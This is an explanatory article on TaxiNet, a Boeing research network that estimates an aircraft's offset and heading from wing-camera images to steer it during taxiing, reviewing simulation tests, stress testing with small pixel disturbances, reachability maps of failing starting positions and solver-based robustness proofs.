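# TaxiNet: verifying a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera

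## What is TaxiNet, and what is it required to do?

TaxiNet is a Boeing research prototype that uses a camera to steer an aircraft on the ground. A neural network uses an image from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the painted centerline and the angle at which it points relative to that line. (A neural network is a chain of simple calculations with hundreds to millions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers using example images whose correct answers are known.) A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Researchers have studied TaxiNet mostly in a flight simulator.

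Boeing, NASA and several university groups have used TaxiNet since about 2018 as a shared test case for how to show that a machine steering by images is safe. The task is about as simple as any in aviation, because the aircraft moves in two dimensions along a painted line at little more than jogging speed. If no one can make a convincing safety argument for taxiing, making one for landing is unlikely to be easier.

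Taxiing by camera also has a practical purpose. In its patent *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway*, Boeing says automatic taxiing relies mainly on GPS, but even the best GPS has limited accuracy, and weather or interference can cut off the signal. Mistakes during taxiing can be serious. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) cites records of taxiing accidents in which people died and aircraft were lost.

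### The aircraft and the loop

Most of the experiments share one setting, which *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes in detail. The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. It taxis at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport in Washington State. A camera on the right wing provides one image per second. X-Plane draws the runway, light and weather, and calculates how the aircraft moves.

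The cross-track error, written p or CTE, is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline in metres. The heading error, written θ or HE, is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centerline. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) measures cross-track error from the nose wheel and counts positions right of the line as positive and left as negative. In the patent, Boeing measures from a central point of the aircraft. The difference matters because, on an aircraft with 5 m between front and back wheels and a heading error of 10 degrees, the nose wheel is almost 0.9 m further to one side than the main wheels, which is more than half of a 1.5 m tolerance.

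The camera, network, controller and aircraft form a closed loop, in which each output changes the next input. A wrong estimate changes where the aircraft goes, and therefore what the next image shows. The network's average accuracy on a fixed set of test images does not show whether the aircraft will stay on the pavement, because small errors in the same direction can add up, while a large error in a single image may do no harm.

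### Origin and sponsors

Staudinger, Jorgensen and Margineantu built the simulation environment X-TaxiNet at Boeing in 2018. In *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019), Byun, Sharma and colleagues from the University of Minnesota and Collins Aerospace tested two TaxiNet networks from an unnamed industrial partner. They describe the system as a prototype for finding out whether learned components are usable in safety-critical work.

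The US military funded the early work on TaxiNet. Boeing developed it for the Assured Autonomy project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* by Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), a joint paper of Boeing and two University of California campuses. One contract from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory supported both the Minnesota group and the Stanford work of Julian and colleagues.

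NASA's Ames Research Center worked directly with Boeing. In *Case Study*, a product of that work, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) looked for patterns of activity inside a centerline-tracking network that explain its correct and incorrect answers. NASA's University Leadership Initiative also gave Stanford a grant that helped pay for the best-known proof about the system, which Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) presented in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*.

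Researchers still use the TaxiNet benchmark, although the project that produced it has ended. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the report on a contest between verification programs, lists a TaxiNet network among the test problems. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses a simplified version of TaxiNet as one of four case studies.

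The design in Boeing's patent is similar to TaxiNet but more elaborate. It has cameras on both wings, and the network receives the left and right images as separate channels. A Kalman filter then combines each new estimate with earlier ones, so a single outlier has little effect. The result can correct the GPS position, adjust the rudder, or both. Most academic versions have one camera and no filter, which makes them easier to analyse but probably also easier to disrupt. A product might well keep human oversight. Boeing (2025), reporting on trials of new taxi features at NASA Ames, describes an "auto taxi" function that would steer from gate to runway while the pilots constantly monitor it.

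### How the aircraft moves

Katz and colleagues reduce the aircraft to two equations of motion and one steering law:

p′ = p + v Δt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

Here p′ and θ′ are the values after a time step Δt, v is the speed (5 m/s), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m), and φ is the steering angle. The first equation describes how an aircraft drifts sideways when it points away from the line, and the second describes how turning the wheel swings the nose. The steering law corrects the aircraft's course in proportion to the offset and the heading. The equations of motion use the true values of p and θ, but the steering law has to use the network's estimates.

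The angles in the steering law must be in degrees. Katz and colleagues give their headings in degrees, as does *SAVER* (2024), which uses the same law. The coefficients would also make little sense in radians, since an offset of 5 m would produce a steering angle of 3.7 radians, more than half a full turn. The tangent term gives the change of heading in radians, so it must be converted to degrees before it goes back into the steering law.

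If an aircraft is 5 m to the right of the line and parallel to it, and the estimates are perfect, the controller outputs a steering angle of −0.74 × 5 = −3.7 degrees, a gentle left turn. Holding the wheel there for one second changes the heading by tan(−3.7°) = −0.065 radians, or about −3.7 degrees. Calculating the motion in a single one-second step would leave the offset p at exactly 5 m, because the heading at the start of the step is zero. With small steps, the heading moves from 0 to −3.7 degrees during the second and averages about −1.85 degrees, so the aircraft moves 5 × sin(1.85°) = 0.16 m towards the line, to about 4.84 m.

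One second later the controller commands only −1.95 degrees, since the nose already points at the line. The heading term keeps the aircraft from swinging back and forth across the centerline indefinitely. With perfect estimates, the aircraft comes within 1.5 m of the line after about eight seconds.

If the network always overestimates p by a constant b, the aircraft can settle only at p = −b, because its heading and steering angle must both be zero, which requires −0.74(p + b) = 0. A network that always places the aircraft 1 m too far to the right therefore makes it taxi 1 m to the left of the line for as long as the bias lasts. The controller has no other source of information about position, so it cannot detect the error. The version for an unmanned aircraft in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has a controller that also reacts to the accumulated sum of past errors,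 but this would not correct the bias, because the sum contains it too. The controller would drive the estimated offset to zero and leave the true one at −b.

A constant error in the heading estimate also shifts the aircraft, by 0.44/0.74, or roughly 0.6 m per degree. A constant error of 2.5 degrees therefore puts it about 1.5 m off the line. Errors that change sign from one image to the next are less dangerous, because the aircraft responds slowly enough that they partly cancel.

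### Several networks with one name

"TaxiNet" refers to a task as much as to a network, and a result about one version does not carry over to another. Byun and colleagues received two designs from their partner, MobileNet with 2,358,642 parameters and SimpleNet with 4,515,338, and trained both on 40,000 simulated images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses a different Boeing network, which has 24 layers. On a set of 11,108 images from Boeing, the network's estimates were off by 1.185 m and 7.86 degrees on average.

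The small Stanford network, TinyTaxiNet, has only about 750 adjustable numbers, going by its layer sizes. Julian and colleagues made it small on purpose, because the programs that prove things about networks slow down as networks grow. They first shrink the picture:

1. Crop away the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. Resize the rest to 128 by 256 pixels and turn it grey.
3. Divide it into 128 boxes of 16 by 16 pixels, and replace each box by the average of its 16 brightest pixels.
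4. Shift all values so that their average is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Taking the brightest pixels keeps thin white lines visible against the grey asphalt. Fixing the average brightness makes images taken in dull and bright light look more alike. The result is an image of 8 by 16 grey squares, in which a person could barely make out the edge lines. The network that takes this image as input has three hidden layers with 32 ReLUs in total. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

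TinyTaxiNet is also popular because it is public. *System Safety Monitoring* used it because Boeing's own network was not available to the researchers. Others have built replacements from scratch. The one in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) sorts each image into one of five classes of offset and one of three classes of heading, instead of returning metres and degrees.

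| Version | Input | Network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet and SimpleNet | simulated runway images | about 2.4 and 4.5 million adjustable numbers | Byun and colleagues |
| Network for an unmanned aircraft | 360 × 200, colour | about 100 layers, over 2 million adjustable numbers | *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* |
| TinyTaxiNet | 8 × 16, grey | 3 hidden layers, 32 ReLUs | Julian and colleagues |
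| Boeing's initial version and the Berkeley retrained versions | simulated camera images | same training settings, different training images | Fremont and colleagues |
| Boeing's 24-layer network | 360 × 200, colour | 5 convolutional layers, 3 dense layers before the output | Păsăreanu and colleagues |
| 2025 re-creation | 240 × 320, colour | MobileNetV2 base; 5 offset and 3 heading classes | *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* |

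Some of these networks may be closely related. For example, the unmanned-aircraft network would fit the description of MobileNet. But the papers do not establish this, so it is safer to treat the networks as separate.

Even the Stanford work does not use a single steering law. Julian and colleagues combined the estimates into a rudder command, 0.015 d + 0.008 θ, where d is the cross-track error. The later law differs in more than its units, because it gives heading slightly more weight relative to cross-track error. A failure that occurs under one law therefore need not occur under the other.

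### What counts as safe

The requirements vary, as the networks do. Fremont and colleagues report that Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centerline. They also ran tests in which the aircraft could start up to 8 m from the line, and so could already be breaking this rule. In those tests, they gave the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 m and required it to stay there until the 30-second simulation ended.

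Katz and colleagues require less precision. Their aircraft must move towards the center of the runway and stay within its edges, which are 10 m to either side. Păsăreanu and colleagues use taxiway dimensions and take two limits from Boeing: an offset of 8 m, and a heading of 35 degrees, beyond which the aircraft would be hard to maneuver. *SAVER* starts the aircraft at an offset of 5 m and a heading of 10 degrees, and checks it only once, 100 m later.

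| Requirement | When it applies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1.5 m of the centerline | always | Fremont and colleagues, from Boeing |
| Within 1.5 m of the centerline | from 10 seconds at the latest until the end of a 30-second run | Fremont and colleagues |
| Within 10 m (runway edge), moving towards the center | always for the edge; in time for the center | Katz and colleagues |
| Within 8 m (taxiway edge) and within 35 degrees | always | Păsăreanu and colleagues, from Boeing |
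| Within 1 m of the centerline | after 100 m of taxiing | *SAVER* |

An aircraft that always stays within 1.5 m of the centerline also stays within 8 m and 10 m, but one that stays within 10 m may not meet the tighter limits. Even if TaxiNet is proven never to leave the runway, it may still stray 9 m from the centerline, and it may "fail" a test by straying only 1.6 m. The 10 m limit is also looser than it sounds, because the wheels on one side are already off the runway when the middle of the aircraft reaches the edge.

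### Testing, proof and the trouble with images

There are two broad ways to check a system against such a requirement. One is falsification, which means searching for conditions under which the system violates the requirement. Finding a failure is conclusive because it can be replayed, but finding none does not prove that the system meets the requirement. For example, Julian and colleagues ran 400 random simulations of TinyTaxiNet under four kinds of cloud, and after 20 seconds no aircraft was more than about 1 m from the line. They then searched for small changes to the pixels and found sequences of them that steered the aircraft off the pavement.

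Verification means proving that a stated model of the system meets the requirement in every case the model allows. For a closed loop, the usual method is to calculate the reachable set, which is all the states the system can reach from given starting states. If the reachable set contains no state beyond the runway edge, the modelled aircraft cannot leave the runway.

The exact reachable set is normally too complicated to compute, so the programs compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. Suppose the aircraft starts between 4 and 5 m right of the line, with a heading between −2 and 2 degrees, and the estimates are exact. The steering angle is then between −4.6 and −2.1 degrees. Katz and colleagues bound the next heading by adding the lowest steering effect to the lowest heading and the highest to the highest. With a step of one second, this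 gives a range from −6.6 to −0.1 degrees. The true range is only −4.8 to −1.8 degrees, because the aircraft gets the hardest left turn when it points furthest right, so the lowest heading and the lowest steering angle never occur together.

The wider range includes states that no aircraft reaches, but it also includes every real state, so if the whole range is safe, every real state is safe. If the range includes an unsafe state, that state may be one that no aircraft reaches. In this example, a rule against headings below −6 degrees would fail the check, although no aircraft breaks it. Katz and colleagues therefore label a starting state inconclusive, rather than unsafe, when its range includes an unsafe state.

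This works well when the controller receives p and θ directly. Two ranges of numbers then describe every possible input, and Katz and colleagues covered theirs with a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 in total. TinyTaxiNet takes in 128 pixel values. Even splitting each pixel's range into "dark" and "light" would give 2 to the power of 128 cells, about 3 followed by 38 zeros. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 values.

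More computing power would not solve the problem, because a proof must also specify which images it covers, and no equation defines which patterns of pixels are pictures of a runway. A proof over all possible images would also have to hold for random static, which has no right answer, so it would fail for reasons unrelated to taxiing. A common compromise is to take a real image and allow each pixel to change slightly. The resulting set of images is easy to define, but Katz and colleagues object that it captures noise and misses a change of light or a skid mark, which can alter many pixels by a large amount.

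The aircraft's position does not determine the image either. At the same p and θ, the image may show a painted centerline dash or the gap between two dashes, in sun or under cloud, so the equations of motion cannot specify which images TaxiNet may receive. Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate runway images from p, θ and two extra numbers. This defines the set of images, but the proof then covers only images that the second network can produce.

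## Under what conditions does the aircraft leave the centerline?

The broadest search for TaxiNet's failures is a 2020 study by Fremont and colleagues at Boeing and the University of California. They ran the system about 4,000 times in the X-Plane simulator, varying the light, weather and starting position, and it failed to meet its requirement in almost half of the runs.

Boeing gave the Berkeley members of the team an initial version of TaxiNet without describing its training images, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned how Boeing had trained the network, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published numbers come from the copy, which behaved much like Boeing's original.

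### Describing the test conditions

The team used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates a test, runs it in a simulator, scores the result and stores it in a table. The tests come from a program in Scenic, a language for describing what a scene may contain and how probable each option is. Each time the program runs, it draws a new scene. For TaxiNet it drew three kinds of condition:

- **Time of day:** any time between 6 am and 6 pm, all equally probable.
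- **Weather:** with probability 2/3 no rain, and any of six cloud types from clear to stormy. Otherwise rain at 25% to 100% intensity, with only those cloud types that can produce rain.
- **Starting position:** up to 8 m to either side of the centerline, up to 2,000 m along the runway, and up to 30 degrees off the runway direction.

The team had also painted a tire mark on the simulated runway, but they dropped it because it hardly affected the results.

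Many of these aircraft start outside Boeing's 1.5 m limit, so the team judged the runs by the relaxed rule, the one that allows ten seconds to come within the limit. They wrote both rules in Metric Temporal Logic, a notation for what must be true and when:

Strict rule: □ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

Relaxed rule: ◇[0,10] □ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

The square means "from this moment on", and the diamond means "at some moment in the next ten seconds". The relaxed rule therefore requires the offset to drop to 1.5 m or less within the first ten seconds and stay there.

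VerifAI calculates a robustness score, ρ, which is positive when a run meets the rule with room to spare and negative when it breaks the rule. Unlike a plain pass or fail, the score distinguishes an aircraft that strays 1.6 m from one that strays 30 m. For the strict rule, ρ is the smallest value of 1.5 − |CTE| during the run. For the relaxed rule, it is 1.5 minus the largest offset after the tenth second, because using the full ten seconds can only raise the score. Under the relaxed rule, an aircraft that starts 6 m out and never strays more than 1.2 m after the tenth second scores +0.3. If it drifts out to 4 m later in the run, it scores −2.5.

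### How often the system failed

Random draws were enough to find failures here, although VerifAI can also use its scores to steer the search towards them. The aircraft met the relaxed rule in only 55.2% of the runs. It left the runway in 9.1%, and in the remaining 36% or so it broke the rule but stayed on the runway.

Because the runs are random draws, we can calculate how precise these percentages are. *SAVER* used a standard formula for this in its own test of TaxiNet, which added random noise to the pixels. Estimating a probability to within ε, with at most a β chance of a larger error, takes ln(2/β)/(2ε²) runs. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, that is 381 runs. From a sample of that size, *SAVER* concluded that, with the noise, the aircraft ends within 1 m of the line less often than the 90% target. With the same β, the formula gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for 4,000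 runs.

That precision applies only to scenes drawn from this Scenic program, which makes 6 am as probable as noon and starts about four in five aircraft outside the 1.5 m band. A program that mostly started aircraft near the line at midday would probably give the same network a much better score. The 55.2% is useful for comparing networks on the same test, but it does not predict how often TaxiNet would fail at an airport.

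### Tracing the failures to their causes

To find out why runs failed, Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness score against each condition. Almost every run passed in the late morning, but in the early morning the aircraft consistently failed to follow the line. The team attributed these failures to dim light.

The system performed about equally well everywhere along the runway except between roughly 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the score fell to about −30, meaning the aircraft was more than 30 m from the centerline and far off the runway. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m, and neither the centerline nor the edge markings are clear in camera images from there.

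At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. The system did very well at noon, the brightest time of day, so bright light could not be the cause of the afternoon failures. Comparing images from different hours, the team noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under cloud.

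The team tested this explanation by fixing the aircraft's starting position, removing the clouds and varying only the time of day, once with X-Plane drawing shadows and once without. The score swung up and down through the afternoon with shadows on, and the swings disappeared when the team turned shadows off. This is stronger evidence than they had for the other two causes, because removing the shadows alone made the failure go away. For the early morning and the intersection, they relied on the plots and on looking at the images.

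Some runs failed even at good times and on good stretches of runway. Many of these began at a steep angle or far from the centerline.

To check whether the steering controller, rather than the network, had caused the failures, the team replayed the failing runs with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates, a method called fault localisation. Every run then met the relaxed rule. The replay also showed that the test was fair, because an aircraft with accurate information could always reach the line in time.

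Retraining the network is not necessarily the only remedy. A system with a filter like the one in Boeing's patent might have kept the aircraft on the centerline despite some of the same mistakes.

### Retraining the network

The team retrained the network with the same number of images and the same training settings, changing only the images. In the simplest version, they ran the Scenic program again and saved one image from each scene. In a variant, they used a Halton sampler, which covers the possible conditions more evenly than random draws, which leave clusters and gaps.

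Neither version solved the problem at the intersection, so the team wrote a third program that drew more scenes from the trouble spots. Half of its scenes started between 1,200 and 1,600 m along the runway and 35% started in the first 400 m, each up from a fifth.

| Training images | Met the relaxed rule | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the initial version | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
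| Evenly spread draws from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Draws weighted towards the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on new images made a large difference. The first retrained network performed consistently through the day and under every cloud type. The increase from 82% to 83% could be chance, but the drop from 3.9% to 0.6% is too large to be chance if the tests were of similar size. But the team reports only one network for each training method, and two networks trained on the same images can differ, so the even spacing may not explain all of the improvement.

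The weighted draws helped mainly at the intersection, and only partly. The aircraft now seldom left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centerline. Over the rest of the runway, this network did worse than the other two retrained networks. The total number of images had not changed, so each extra image of the intersection replaced one from elsewhere.

VerifAI can also find where failures are concentrated automatically, using cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly shifts the probabilities in the Scenic program towards scenes that fail. The team applied this method to the first retrained network. After about 1,200 runs, 79% of the probability lay between 1,400 and 1,600 m and another 16% between 1,200 and 1,400 m, the same stretch a person would have picked from an airport map.

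The team then tried to correct the failures of the 82% network by training it further with 20% more images. Success rose to 85% when the added images came from the original Scenic program. It stayed at 82% when they came from the failure scenes that cross-entropy sampling had found, and fell to 73% when they showed only the intersection.

The best network had learned from many intersection images, so the images themselves are not harmful. The problem seems to come from adding a narrow batch late in training, which can undo what a network learned earlier. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make a network safe by fixing its known failures one at a time, because a fix for one stretch of runway made the system worse overall.

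Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, though they add that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that no one intends to deploy. They suggest repeating the cycle of testing and retraining, using more images, and trying a more complex network.

The test behind the 86% was also somewhat easy, because the team tested the retrained networks on the same simulated runway they had learned from. Two of the networks had even trained on exactly the same mix of scenes used in the test. How they would perform at another airport is unknown.

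Random testing is also limited by the number of runs. Even if the aircraft had never left the runway in 4,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,300, at 95% confidence. Showing that departures are much rarer would take many more runs or a different method.

### Searching for small disturbances that add up

Julian and colleagues altered the camera images rather than the scene. Their small network, TinyTaxiNet, had done well in random simulations, so they asked how small a disturbance could push the aircraft off the taxiway if every image were disturbed in the worst possible way. They counted an offset of more than 10 m from the centerline as a failure.

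In their method, adaptive stress testing, a search program tries to make the controller fail. At each step the program picks a disturbance, the simulator moves the aircraft forward, and the program receives a reward that depends on how probable the disturbance was. If a run ends without a failure, the program receives a heavy penalty, which is larger the further the aircraft was from failing. The program therefore learns to cause a failure first and then to look for a more probable way of causing it. The method needs no equations for the aircraft or the camera, only a simulator that can load a situation, advance it by one step, and report whether the run has ended and whether it ended in failure.

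Even a small image of 128 pixels allows far too many disturbances to try them all, so the team used Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks. They set a limit δ on how much any pixel may change, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. They then used Marabou to check whether any disturbance within that limit could change the rudder command by more than a given amount. Whenever Marabou found one, they tried a larger amount, until Marabou showed that no such disturbance existed. This gave them close to the largest possible change in the rudder command to the left or right for each image. The search program then had to choose only a direction and a size at each step, instead of 128 separate pixel changes.

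To choose the sequence, the team mostly used Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds a branching tree of possible sequences, estimates how each branch ends by playing it out with random choices, and spends more effort on the promising ones. A search took between one and six hours. With a choice of only two disturbances per image, the strongest push left and the strongest push right, they found a sharp threshold:

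| Largest change to any pixel (δ) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | no failure found; the aircraft stays within 5 m of the line |
| 0.027 | no failure found |
| 0.028 | off the taxiway after 26 steps |
| 0.029 | off after 24 steps |
| 0.035 | off after 21 steps |
| 0.040 | off after 11 steps |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 steps on the usual scale of 255 grey levels, which is hard to see. Random noise is much less dangerous. The team tried 5,000 random disturbances per image, with a limit of 0.035, and used the one that changed the rudder most. This took about as long as running Marabou, but the aircraft never went more than 5 m from the line. A tester who used only random noise would have concluded that the network was fairly robust.

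At 0.040, constant pushing in one direction forces the aircraft off the left side. At 0.035, the controller corrects too strongly for this to work, but the search found that the disturbances could first turn the aircraft right and then sharply left, so that it crossed the centerline at an angle and kept going. When the search had six disturbances to choose from, it found a longer version of this sequence, in which the aircraft swings from side to side, further each time, and leaves the taxiway after 46 steps.

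The largest changes in the rudder command came while the aircraft was crossing the centerline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the team replayed the same disturbance strategy from different starting points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge if it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway otherwise. The disturbances also darkened the edge lines until they were hard to see, which suggests that the network uses those lines for its estimates.

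The team also tried deep Q-learning, in which a second neural network learns which disturbance to choose from any position. This took 24 to 36 hours and did worse than tree search when there were few disturbances to choose from, but with six it found a failure in 27 steps instead of 46. It also found failures from many starting positions, while each tree search covered one.

Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure. To measure likelihood, the team assumed that the sizes of disturbances follow a bell curve around zero. Their published scores fit a curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts a disturbance of 0.028 at 2.8 standard deviations from the middle and one of 0.040 at four. By this measure the 11-step failure is more likely than the 26-step one, because it requires fewer unusual images in a row. The curve is not based on camera data, so the scores can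 be used to rank failures but not to estimate how often one would happen.

Real runways do not produce disturbances like these either, because the disturbances change with every image and are computed using exact knowledge of the network, whereas a skid mark or puddle stays in place. Fremont and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that shadows and intersections could easily occur in reality. The stress test is therefore better for finding what a network depends on than for estimating danger.

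The search found no failure at a disturbance limit of 0.027, but that does not prove the limit is safe. Tree search can miss sequences that cause failure, and each search began from a single position near the center of the taxiway.

### Mapping the starting positions that fail

Both methods simulate one run at a time. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, instead mapped all the starting positions from which the aircraft leaves the runway. They tested the network and steering law of Katz and colleagues on the same runway at Grant County airport, and counted an offset of 10 m or more as failure.

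The analysis began with a grid of about a million aircraft states, with 101 values each for the offset, the heading and the distance along the runway. For each state, X-Plane drew the image, the network estimated position and heading from it, and the controller turned the estimates into a steering command. The distance along the runway matters because it determines whether the camera sees a dash, a gap or some other marking. With distance included and the time of day fixed, each state has exactly one image and one command.

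The next step works out what happens from each state without simulating every run. For each starting state x, they compute a value V, the smallest distance to the runway edge during the run:

V(x) = the smallest value of 10 − |p| over the whole run

If V is zero or less, the aircraft leaves the runway. This is the same kind of score as VerifAI's ρ, with 10 m in place of 1.5 m. The saving comes from the fact that runs overlap. If the aircraft moves from state A to state B in the next instant, then V at A is either the margin at A itself or V at B, whichever is smaller. Once the program knows the value at B, it need not simulate the rest of the run from A. The continuous version of this rule is the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and the set of states with V ≤ 0 is called the backward reachable tube. (The same equation can also handle any network whose errors stay within a stated bound, but here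 it describes one particular network.)

The whole calculation took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent drawing images and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a full run from every grid state, at six seconds each, would have taken about 67.5 days.

They also computed the map for an aircraft with perfect estimates. Some starting positions fail even then, because an aircraft close to the edge and pointing outwards cannot turn in time. The network causes only the additional failures on the map computed with its own estimates. Most of these are near the two edges of the runway, where an aircraft facing away from the center has little of the runway in view and the estimates become poor. The failing region is larger on the right side of the runway because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway from there.

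One failing region was unexpectedly large. It covered aircraft that started about 110 m along the runway, to the right of the centerline and pointing away from it. In a simulated run from this region, the aircraft steered towards a painted marking at the side of the runway, as if that were the centerline, and went off the edge. When the researchers covered the marking in the image with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied normally, so removing the suspected cause prevented the failure, as it had with Boeing's shadow.

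At 9 pm the same starting position was safe because the marking was too dark to disrupt the network's estimate. The error in the estimated offset shrank as the researchers dimmed the marking in a series of test images. But darkness was harmful about 190 m along the runway, near the left edge, where the aircraft taxied safely in the morning but left the runway at night because the centerline was hard to see.

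It took an average of 145 random simulations to find one failure caused by the marking, and a tester would still have had to work out the cause from that single failure. The map shows such failures as a connected region, which makes a common cause easier to spot, but a person still had to look at the images to identify it.

The map is an approximation, so a state it marks as safe is not proven safe. The grid points are 0.22 m apart across the runway, 1.5 m apart along it and 0.56 degrees apart in heading, and the calculation estimates everything between them. It also assumes that the aircraft follows a simple set of equations exactly. Each map covers one runway at one time of day.

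The computation grows quickly as conditions are added to the grid. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) therefore trains a neural network to approximate V, and covers five runways, three times of day, and clear and overcast skies. This makes larger searches practical, but the trained network can overestimate or underestimate V, so the resulting map is even further from a proof than the one computed on the grid.

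Neither clouds nor the aircraft's evening shadow changed the failing region much at Grant County. This seems to contradict the Boeing study, though the two studies tested different networks. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the weak effect of clouds to the averaging that shrinks the image, which removes most of the difference between a clear and an overcast scene. The same step may well weaken shadows. The two studies also define failure differently. A shadow that pushed the aircraft 4 m off the centerline would fail Boeing's requirement but would not appear on a map of runway departures.

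Chakraborty and colleagues used the failing images to train a detector for dangerous views, and also tried retraining the network. They took images from failing states at Grant County, in the morning and at night under clear skies, and added them to the original training set. They had to repeat these images enough to affect the training, while keeping enough ordinary images for the network to continue doing what it already did well.

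The failing region shrank by 20%. On a runway at Atlanta, which had supplied none of the added images, the average error over 125 random runs fell by 10%, but the aircraft did worse from some starting positions. Some of the remaining failures occurred where another runway joins from the right, a layout missing from the added images.

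## What can be proved about the network on its own?

A simulator tests one image at a time, but a solver such as Marabou can check an infinite set of images at once if the set has a simple description, such as a lower and upper limit for each pixel. The easiest such proofs cover only the network, not the controller or the aircraft.

### Local robustness

A network is locally robust at a test image if it returns nearly the same estimate for every image close to that one. For a network f that estimates the cross-track error, and a test image x, the requirement on every other image x′ is:

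if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ at every pixel i, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ

As in the stress tests of Julian and colleagues, δ is the largest change to any pixel. The tolerance τ is the largest acceptable change in the estimate, in metres.

Suppose the network estimates an offset of 2 m, with δ = 0.004 and τ = 3 m. A change of 0.004 is about one of the 255 steps between black and white. A proof then guarantees that the estimate stays between −1 and 5 m, whichever pixels become one step lighter or darker. The image has 128 pixels, so there are about 10⁶¹ such combinations, far too many to test.

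To prove this, the solver looks for a counterexample, an image within the pixel limits that moves the estimate too far. If the solver fixes which ReLUs pass their input on and which return zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 128 ReLUs allow up to 2 to the power of 128 combinations. When δ is small, many ReLUs cannot switch, which rules out most combinations and makes proofs about small neighbourhoods feasible.

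In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues ran 200 such checks on two small taxiing networks with 128 and 176 ReLUs. They allowed pixel changes of one to four brightness steps and tolerances of 3 or 9 m, and checked only for overestimates. With its best settings, Marabou proved 149 cases, found counterexamples in 35 and left 16 unresolved after an hour. The share of cases proved, about 75%, doesn't measure how robust the networks are, because the team chose the limits to get a mixture of outcomes, with more proofs than counterexamples.

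Solvers have improved since. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) covers three larger taxiing networks, with 90 checks each and pixel changes of up to 0.06. A new search method settled 89, 71 and 88 of the checks, each within an hour. A simpler method settled only two on the second network. That network has 2,048 ReLUs but was harder to check than the one with 2,752, so size alone does not determine difficulty.

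The tolerances in these two studies range from 2 to 9 m, while Fremont and colleagues report that Boeing's main requirement is to stay within 1.5 m of the centerline. Both studies set out to measure solver speed, and their results are not evidence that TaxiNet is safe.

### Two other Boeing networks

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues at Imperial College London and Boeing used a solver named Venus to check two networks that Boeing built for the same DARPA project as TaxiNet (*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, 2021). Neither network steers a taxiing aircraft, but the study gives an idea of how much can be proved about larger networks.

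The first network classifies the obstacle in a camera image as a vehicle, a person or something new. It has roughly 100,000 neurons and takes colour images of 255 by 255 pixels. The team picked 20 images that the network had classified correctly and asked whether any small change to the pixels could alter the classification.

| Largest change to any pixel | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided after two hours |
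|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A camera with 256 brightness levels records brightness in steps of about 0.004 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. All 26 proofs concern changes smaller than one step, which such a camera cannot record. At 0.01, or two to three steps, Venus proved nothing and found counterexamples for half the images. In one counterexample, the network classified a vehicle as an unknown object.

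The second network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. It receives eight numbers giving the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle, and estimates the probability of a collision. If the estimate is above 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing. Venus settled every check in less than a second. The network still classified all 50 safe situations as safe under the largest changes tested. Of 50 collision situations, 48 passed under the smallest changes and 45 under the largest.

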